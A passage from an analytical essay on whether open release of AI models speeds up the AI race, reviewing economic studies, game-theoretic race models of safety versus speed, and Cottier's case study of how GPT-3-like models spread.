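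*Open Sourcing GPTs* provides evidence that open releases stimulate research. After Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by people who worked on language models rose by 40% to 140% relative to that of programmers outside AI. The increase began before the release of GPT-4, which came out less than three weeks after LLaMA. LLaMA's effect is still hard to separate from that of other AI developments that year, and more activity on GitHub need not mean faster progress at the frontier.

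The same work also supports the argument about profits. In its theoretical model, building a new AI model generally becomes less worthwhile as the best open one improves, and eventually only large companies continue. That could leave fewer developers near the front, whereas Bostrom expected openness to produce more. But part of the effect comes from the assumption that a new AI model costs more to build when the existing open one is better.

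Both sides assume that open models compete with closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open and closed models' shares of use in one marketplace move with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that they do compete. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) draws on the history of software to argue that pressure from open alternatives kept closed developers innovating. It also points out that only a minority of AI customers have the chips and staff to turn published weights into a working service. Other customers would have to spend money to use even a free model, so a closed developer can charge more than the 2024 argument allows.

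The best data on the pressure on developers to keep improving their models come from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by about 96% in a year. Newer models from rivals accounted for roughly four fifths of the loss, and price cuts accounted for almost none. Developers therefore responded to competition by releasing new models rather than by selling old ones more cheaply.

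This fits the view that competition forces leaders to keep moving, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The four-fifths figure covers both closed and open rivals, so we can't tell how much more slowly leaders would move if all their rivals were closed. The total market also grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so models still on sale after a year earned about as much in dollars as before. A developer that stood still therefore lost share much faster than income. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not buy through OpenRouter, and they probably switch more slowly.

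The profit argument seems sound for a single company that cares only about money, and it may well apply to a small developer deciding whether to build a frontier model. The replies to it seem more convincing for the few companies already at the front, which compete with each other and, in a fast-growing market, can pay for the next model even while their share of revenue falls. However, nobody has isolated the effect of open models on how fast these companies work.

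### Winning customers and catching up

An entrant can win customers without catching up in research. Xu and colleagues assume that the entrant's model is as capable as the incumbent's from the start. No developer in their analysis does any research, and openness affects only who serves the deployer. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, the free model improves as people use it, so it can close the gap with the leader's model by itself. The gap disappears at once if the leader opens its own model. But the leader does this only when its lead is already small, so its openness mostly helps entrants that have nearly caught up.

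Leads in capability also last longer than leads in the market. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a new release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, 40% to 50% of that lead disappears within a year. The model loses nearly all of its revenue share over the same period. Someone who judged by revenue share would therefore think that rivals were catching up in capability much faster than they were.

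Revenue can also understate how close a developer is to a dangerous capability. A developer can already have that capability in a system it has not released, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and analysing fees and customers would not reveal it. The market models assume that a more capable model is better for everyone, so none of them includes accidents or a reason to hold a model back.

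Markets still matter to the race because revenue pays for research. A startup that loses its customers to a free model may have to drop out, whereas Meta can fund its models with advertising revenue and a government can use taxes. If open models remove most of the profit from selling AI, the developers that remain at the front may be those with other sources of funding.

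## Does a closer or better-informed race make developers less careful?

The market models of openness leave out accidents, but several models of the AI race include them. In these race models, a developer can go faster by taking less care, and how much care it takes depends on how close its rivals are and what it knows about them. Openness can change both. Publishing a training method or releasing weights gives rivals capability, which usually narrows the lead, whereas publishing test scores only reveals how far a developer has got. Some releases do both. For example, anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the model and learns how good Moonshot has become.

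### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

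A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The teams choose under one of three levels of information. With no information, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own. With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, as they would if all developers disclosed their progress accurately.

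### How much safety can the leader afford?

Take two teams with public information, and call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly what winning is worth to it. The follower lets the leader win if

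*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give this rule.

| Lead, with enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

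With a lead of 0.2 and safety of 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would overtake, because it would get 0.3 by doing so and only 0.25 by holding back. Bostrom argued verbally that a short lead can rule out a pause. In this model, the leader's safety falls gradually as its lead shrinks, and a release that halves the lead also halves the safety.

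The percentages depend on the assumption that complete safety requires giving up exactly one unit of capability, so they are not forecasts. If a developer publishes safety techniques that halve this sacrifice, the leader can be twice as safe for the same loss of capability. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level would return to 0.4, so publishing safety techniques along with a capability could make up for the narrower lead.

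Lower enmity could also make up for a smaller lead. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. If sharing cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, safety stays at 0.4. If enmity falls by less than half, the race becomes more dangerous. Nobody has measured how much a release reduces enmity among competitors, but I would be surprised if it often halved it.

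### More teams, more enmity, more information

The next table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might have, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
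| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity raises the risk whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when information is private and μ is large. In that case only teams with low capability skimp on safety, and adding teams makes it less likely that one of them wins. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

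Armstrong and colleagues interpret μ as the importance of capability compared with risk-taking, but it also measures how far apart the teams' capabilities are likely to be. If sharing halves every gap between the teams, the effect is the same as halving μ. The first two rows show that this raises the risk under all three information conditions.

The paper's abstract states that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas support only part of this claim, as the paper later acknowledges. The risk is never higher when teams have no information than when they have some, but this result is of little use to developers today because they constantly test their own models. Having no information was more realistic in 2013, since nobody knew which approach would lead to powerful AI. The practical choice now is between private and public information,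 and disclosure lowers the risk in some rows of the table and raises it in another.

Suppose enmity is 0.5, μ is 1, and the leader has a capability of 0.9. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40% whatever the rival's capability. If both teams disclose their capabilities and the rival's is 0.1, the leader chooses complete safety and the risk disappears. If the rival's is 0.85, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Disclosure reduces the risk here whenever the rival is more than 0.3 behind.

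As μ grows, the risk of disaster under disclosure rises relative to the risk under private information. A disaster under private information requires a winner with low capability, so both teams must be weak. Under public information, two strong teams can also produce a disaster if they are close in capability. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, disclosure is riskier once μ is above about 1.7.

### When the better team can lose

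Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They model two states, with performance *k* equal to capability minus safety, and give state 1 this chance of winning:

P(1 wins) = *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant rather than enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 is 0.1 ahead in performance, it wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 99% of the time when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one, with the same rule for the leader's safety.

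More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. In the main numerical comparison, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below. Two states that know they are nearly level have the strongest incentive to cut corners, but that incentive quickly disappears once luck plays a part. A state that doesn't know its rival's position adjusts more slowly.

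It is hard to say whether decisiveness in AI is high or low. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when success depends on finding an idea that works. Training ever larger models looks like the first case, which would make disclosure more dangerous, but a lab waiting for an algorithmic breakthrough is closer to the second. The atomic bomb project moved from the second case to the first. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining time fairly well, and it spent far more to speed up the work.

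Losers can also cause accidents, for instance by testing a dangerous system before they drop out. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include this risk, both states become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but only partly controls the danger. If nobody knows either state's capability, enmity is 0.9, and the two states matter equally for overall safety, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered (unless it could have managed complete safety anyway). Open releases that let more developers build dangerous systems could therefore make even the leader less careful.

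### Followers who give up and rivals who look stronger than they are

A follower that learns it is far behind may stop competing, because it could win only by abandoning almost all safety and would rather let a careful leader succeed. The leader also has to know this, or it will keep neglecting safety to stay ahead of a rival that has already given up. Disclosure therefore works best when both sides learn the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as an example. Both could have built nuclear weapons but would have been far behind the existing nuclear powers. They also had other reasons for restraint, including the risk of international retaliation.

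A hostile follower may behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in a related model by Stafford and others, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This is a serious objection to the view that a longer lead is always safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the follower never wins, so its choice never causes a disaster.

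Wrong beliefs about the gap also affect the risk of disaster. If a leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 60%. Accurate disclosure by the rival would remove this extra danger. The opposite mistake can make the race safer. If the same leader thinks it is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety of 0.8, the follower overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster is about 40%. But the leader then loses the race, so it has good reason to avoid this mistake and may prefer to overestimate its rivals.

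Governments have overestimated rivals before. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to work on the atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet factories. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4.

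Emery-Xu and colleagues present the missile case as a race that better information might have prevented. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it learned it was ahead. Correcting an overestimate doesn't necessarily stop a programme already under way. Khrushchev's bluff also shows why a developer's own claims are a poor substitute for tests that outsiders can check.

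Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Domingos and Han, in which pairs of players chose between safe and faster unsafe development over several rounds. A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything it had earned. There was no clear difference in behaviour between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. Exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice. This suggests that people react to what they see of their rivals. In this game, however, a disaster hurt only the player who caused it. Pham and colleagues ran the same game with AI agents, but seven models behaved so differently that they are no guide to how companies would act.

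### What if rivals can see each other slow down?

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so neither can respond if a rival slows down. Two models from 2026 allow such responses. The first, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still at the same level. Each is willing to stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

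If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, this happens when firms take more than 15 years on average to notice a stop (if one unit of time is a year). So even slow monitoring could be enough to rule out this equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop can also exist at longer delays.

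Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may be facing a rival that would never stop. Faster detection makes it less risky to stop first, because a sensible rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, which can prevent the two from stopping together. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years, the firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

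This is the best theoretical argument I know of that a little more transparency can do harm, but it applies only to a narrow range of beliefs. By the paper's formulas, faster detection does harm in this example only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival would ever stop is between roughly 7% and 12%.

In the second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of that research. The firms can race or keep pace with safety research. If they see each other's new capabilities only when those are deployed, either firm can secretly race for a while and build a lead before the other responds.

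How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. Suppose that research at full speed raises a firm's profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%, that safety research moves at half the top speed of capability research, and that firms discount future profits by 10% a year. With these invented inputs, the model gives the following limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster while capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
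|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None, because firms race even without a delay |
| 3% | About 6 months |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

Developers could shorten the delay by disclosing what their unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, follow a company's internal work. Rivals would then learn about a burst of progress without learning how to copy it. Disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay in this version of the model.

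In the newer model, a close race can be safe. When firms pace, a follower races until it catches up, and a leader that is not too far above the level of safety research may wait for it. Both then advance together at a safe speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader's safety falls to zero as the follower catches up. The results differ mainly because firms in the newer model can punish a rival that speeds up, while teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and so cannot.

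The number of competitors still matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold an industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. The firms then shift resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of disaster. Openness could have this effect if it helped new developers compete for the same chips and engineers. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

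### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also share technology only with a follower that agrees not to race. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain between two states. Each can do research, which produces useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

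Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, they return to racing permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to be first, and the follower gets technology without paying to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is testing anything new. The model leaves out spending on safety, but a leader without a competitor would also be under less pressure to cut that spending.

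In one numerical example, the bargain works at only one size of gap:

| Leader's advantage in discoveries | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

When the gap is 1, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. When it is 3, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it won't offer anything in return for the follower's restraint. Openness that narrowed the gap from 3 to 2 would therefore make the bargain possible, but narrowing it further to 1 would make it impossible again.

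Higher stakes can make the bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the bargain fails whatever the gap between leader and follower, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. But if the everyday benefits of AI research are low, a follower that is far behind gives up even if it gets nothing in return.

Paying the follower to stop its research can fail where sharing technology with it would work. While the follower does no research, the leader pulls further ahead and eventually has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the agreement.

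The bargain can sometimes hold despite poor monitoring. A follower that can research in secret may still prefer not to if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely to expose it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to hand over when a transfer is due, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

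An open release can't serve as the leader's side of the bargain, because the follower gets it whether or not it holds back. The leader would have to share privately and be able to stop sharing, as in the club that Young proposed. The follower must also be able to resume its research. In the model, it can do so at any time with the same chance of success as before, but a company that had done no research for two years would probably have lost its best staff. I therefore find the bargain more plausible between governments than between companies.

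Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had first agreed on a draft focused on stopping the spread of weapons. Other countries, several of them capable of building a bomb within about a decade, insisted on something in return. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

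Technology sharing only partly explains why countries refrained from building nuclear weapons. Some relied on nuclear-armed allies for protection, and some studies found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb. One historian, Swango, denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, while everyone keeps access to today's safe applications. This would require more of the leaders than Stafford and Trager's bargain, which lets the leader continue developing AI. Under that bargain, the leader would also share the kind of knowledge that leads to transformative AI, whereas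 a country with a civilian reactor is still some way from a bomb. If the leader's own research stalled, each further transfer would bring the follower closer to overtaking it.

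## What happened after GPT-3 was published?

Most models of openness assume how much a rival gains from a release. Ben Cottier tried to estimate that gain for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could attempt many kinds of task after reading a few examples in the user's request. OpenAI published the design and the training settings. It did not release the weights or training code, but it soon began offering access through an API.

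Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* contains Cottier's case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models, carried out mostly in 2022. Six of the eight met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which is roughly one trained to predict text with at least a third as much computing as GPT-3. The other two were weaker but helped explain why some developers fell short. He collected dates, costs, team sizes and release decisions from papers, code and about 30 experts. He then judged how much earlier or later a model would have appeared if its developers had known more or less about previous work.

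### How long did the followers take?

According to Cottier, it took 7 months after GPT-3 was published for someone else to have a better model, and 23 months for someone to release one about as good. Google's sister company DeepMind developed the better model, Gopher, and Meta released the other, OPT-175B, which was an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3.

The two figures measure different things. The 7 months run from GPT-3's paper to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020, but DeepMind did not publish Gopher for another year. The 23 months run from one paper to the other. GPT-3 itself had probably finished training in October 2019, by Cottier's best guess, so OpenAI had the capability seven months before outsiders read about it. His dates allow three comparisons:

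| Months between | GPT-3 and Gopher | GPT-3 and OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's paper and the end of the other model's training | 7 | about 20 |
| The two papers | 19 | 23 |
| The end of training for each model | about 14 | about 27 |

The last row is the most relevant measure of lag for the question of who has a capability first. By that measure, DeepMind was over a year behind, twice the headline figure.

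The 23-month figure has a different weakness. OPT-175B was neither fully open nor clearly as good as GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access. OPT-175B's accuracy was on average about 2% lower than GPT-3's on 14 tests, which only just met his standard for a copy. Users complained that it was much worse in practice, and Cottier later said he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. By July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model from the international project BigScience. But in November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the open lag was at least two and a half years.

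### Four ways for a capability to spread

Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms. The first three are ways for a developer to acquire what another already has. The fourth, multiple discovery, is the alternative explanation that the second developer made the same discovery independently.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | A developer makes its model, code or data public | BLOOM's weights |
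| Replication | Someone trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance | OPT-175B, on the test scores |
| Incremental research | Someone makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model | Gopher |
| Multiple discovery | Two developers reach the same result independently | No clear case |

He also considered leaks and theft but found no known cases among these models.

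For the first two years, GPT-3-like models came mainly from incremental research. Cottier counted nine built this way before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. Companies that could afford to copy GPT-3 generally preferred to outdo it, with a larger model or one for another language, because a new result gets more attention than a copy. Counting only exact copies would therefore have made GPT-3 seem much harder to match than it was.

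Counting incremental research as diffusion doesn't show how much the earlier work contributed, though. GPT-3 may have helped Gopher's developers a lot or very little, depending on what they would have done if OpenAI had not published it.

### What held the followers back?

Smaller developers mainly lacked computing power. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and its would-be copy show how much they needed (the brackets are 90% intervals, meaning that he gave a 90% chance to the true figure lying inside them):

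| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

He estimated that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost only about $660,000. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with a university or a state body.

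The final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, and much of that saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Cottier thinks that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings saved a developer copying the model only about 8% of the computing cost (1–20%). A much larger saving came from an algorithmic insight DeepMind published in March 2022, with evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By Cottier's calculation, a developer who applied this insight could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters and a third of the computing.

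Lack of expertise was the next obstacle, though money could partly make up for it. A developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed the skills and hardware of the top three to seven labs, because it could hardly afford a failed training run. With $10 million, a team of about four people with two years' experience between them might have been enough.

Some groups relied on sponsors to cover the cost. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to reproduce GPT-3 using free chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, which wanted to test its hardware. It trained a model with 20 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 had. The model's main developer thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to reproduce GPT-3 in full and lacked only the chips, though Cottier suspected this was overconfident. BigScience was more successful in finding support, with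 French research agencies providing about €3 million of computing for BLOOM.

Free software also helped EleutherAI, BigScience and Meta, which all used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's code for training a large model across many chips. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published its own training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months earlier and Meta two weeks earlier. He doubts that code released a year or more after a model would speed up the leading labs by more than a month, since they already have their own code. So this kind of openness mostly changed how many developers could follow, and had little effect on which labs led.

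Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 gives a rough check on the importance of computing. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports that two graduate students at Brown University trained an equivalent and put it online that August. Google gave them free computing because, one of them said, it wanted to show what its chips could do. A German undergraduate had already alarmed people with his own attempt, which used computing worth about $43,000. His model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, and he decided not to release it. GPT-3 needed over 100 times as much computing as GPT-2, and the first serious copy took almost four times as long to appear. Shevlane attributes the slower replication to this difference in scale. But OpenAI had also released much of GPT-2's code, which the undergraduate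 described as about 80% of what he needed, so the two cases differ in openness as well as in cost.

### What DeepMind and Google were missing

DeepMind and Google had the chips, data and engineers to build something like GPT-3, but Rethink Priorities concludes that they had not realised a much larger language model would be worth the money. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI published scaling laws showing that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, training text and computing power. The basic idea was therefore already public when the GPT-3 paper came out. GPT-3 confirmed that the pattern continued at a much larger scale and showed how useful the resulting model was.

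DeepMind was already building larger language models when the GPT-3 paper came out. Google was paying less attention, and Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. A former Google engineer told him that the company clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

Bostrom had left open whether algorithms or computing power were the bottleneck. The bottleneck turned out to differ between followers, and a published insight was most useful to companies that already had the chips.

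Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of sponsored computing and open tools. OpenAI had tried to limit the publicity by writing a deliberately dull paper and skipping its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early API access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. A developer can therefore show rivals what is possible by letting customers use a model, even if it keeps the weights and code secret.

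I find this ranking plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the excitement changed what any particular leading lab did, and he could not separate its effect from the effects of the paper or of inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, about when GPT-3 finished training. He told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

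### Would someone else have found it anyway?

Publishing GPT-3 revealed little if another lab was about to build the same thing. Some evidence suggests one was. DeepMind had already started, the scaling laws were public, and people at OpenAI worried that a rival would publish first. But nobody announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. That was enough time to start and finish such a project after reading about GPT-3. Cottier concludes that multiple discovery, in which labs reach the same result independently, played no significant part, and that without the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, the discovery would have taken others six months (range 1–18 months).

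He reached this number in two steps. First he estimated how much earlier GPT-3 came than people in the field would have expected, by combining three methods:

| Method | Expected date of a model like GPT-3 | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in the computing used to train models | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, for unusually large models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
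| One researcher's opinion | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months. He then lowered this figure to six months, partly because the former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018.

The estimate depends heavily on how Cottier weighted the methods. Equal weights would give an average of 13 months instead of 11, and using only the method he trusted most would give 2 months. None of the methods directly measures what rivals were planning, and Cottier says he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's or Google's plans at the time.

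It is also unclear when the six months begin. The sensible reading is that without GPT-3's paper, rivals would have finished six months later than they did, since he says the figure is the same as his estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google. Gopher would then have been ready around June 2021 instead of December 2020. He can't mean six months from the paper's publication, because a rival working without it would then have succeeded in November 2020, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher with the paper's help.

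On this reading, publication shortened OpenAI's lead over DeepMind from about 20 months to 14. The 90% interval runs from OpenAI giving up one month of a 15-month lead to giving up 18 months of a 32-month lead. Losing one month would hardly matter to a developer that wanted half a year for safety work, but losing 18 might.

### Delayed papers

Developers can delay publication rather than publish at once or never. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both developers seem to have delayed partly to hold back wide access to a powerful model.

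An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about advanced AI, but that a few months didn't really count. The same employee described the wait as tense, because being beaten to publication would have been damaging. A scientist in Heesen's game takes the same risk by hiding a finished stage. But no rival announced a comparable model for another year, so OpenAI could probably have waited longer without losing priority.

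Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models, though he did not estimate by how much. A four-month delay probably can't set a rival back by much more than four months, and the effect is smaller if the rival is making progress independently. Still, four months is sizeable compared with the six months he estimates for the effect of publishing at all.

### When other people's releases fill the gaps

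One developer's secrecy has a limited effect because a closed model becomes easier to reproduce as other people publish the pieces needed to make one. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. OpenAI did not release the software or the text it had used to train GPT-3. In 2021, Nvidia's researchers published a method and code for training models of that size across thousands of chips. EleutherAI published a large collection of text. Meta then used Nvidia's code and part of EleutherAI's text to train OPT-175B, and shared the weights with researchers.

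Cottier considers software tools the most important driver of such cascades so far, followed by the details that accumulate across many papers, and then by smaller open models and public datasets. His ranking is a personal judgement, but the chain of events behind OPT-175B is well documented.

The formal models can also understate how much a rival gains from a cascade of releases. Mladenovic and colleagues add up the gains from separate releases, but training code is more useful to someone who also has the text to train on. A leader deciding whether to publish one more piece would therefore need to know what its rivals can already get elsewhere.

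Once a model's weights are public, using the model is much cheaper than building one. Cottier estimates that someone running BLOOM on rented chips could generate 150 million words in a day for $240. Even the largest practical deployment would cost about a fifth (10–68%) as much as developing such a model. He therefore thinks that anyone who wants to limit the spread of a capability should concentrate on development.

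### How far does the GPT-3 case carry over?

Cottier acknowledges that his estimates are uncertain. Many of his intervals span a factor of ten, and he got information directly from the developers of only three of the models. His best guess for how much time EleutherAI saved by reusing GPT-3's settings is one month in his summary and two weeks in his detailed account. I would trust the dates and the broad account of what each group lacked, but his estimates of publication's effects are educated guesses. In particular, I would not use the six-month figure in a formal model without its interval.

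Other capabilities have spread much faster. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August people could download Stable Diffusion, a rival model from much less wealthy developers. Training an image generator took far less computing than training GPT-3, which fits Cottier's view of the main obstacle but also means that the 23-month lag was not typical.

A bigger problem is that the developers in all his cases published their model's architecture, training process and settings. Followers could read most of the method, so it isn't surprising that they lacked chips more than knowledge. We can't learn from the case how long they would have taken if everyone had kept the method secret, or how much they would have learned by other means, such as training on a rival's outputs.

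Cottier expected this openness to decline. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed on average, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Both forecasts look right. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method, and Google's Gemini models are closed. The field as a whole kept publishing, although a large number of papers can still leave out how the best models work. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) analysed 16,979 papers and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were new.

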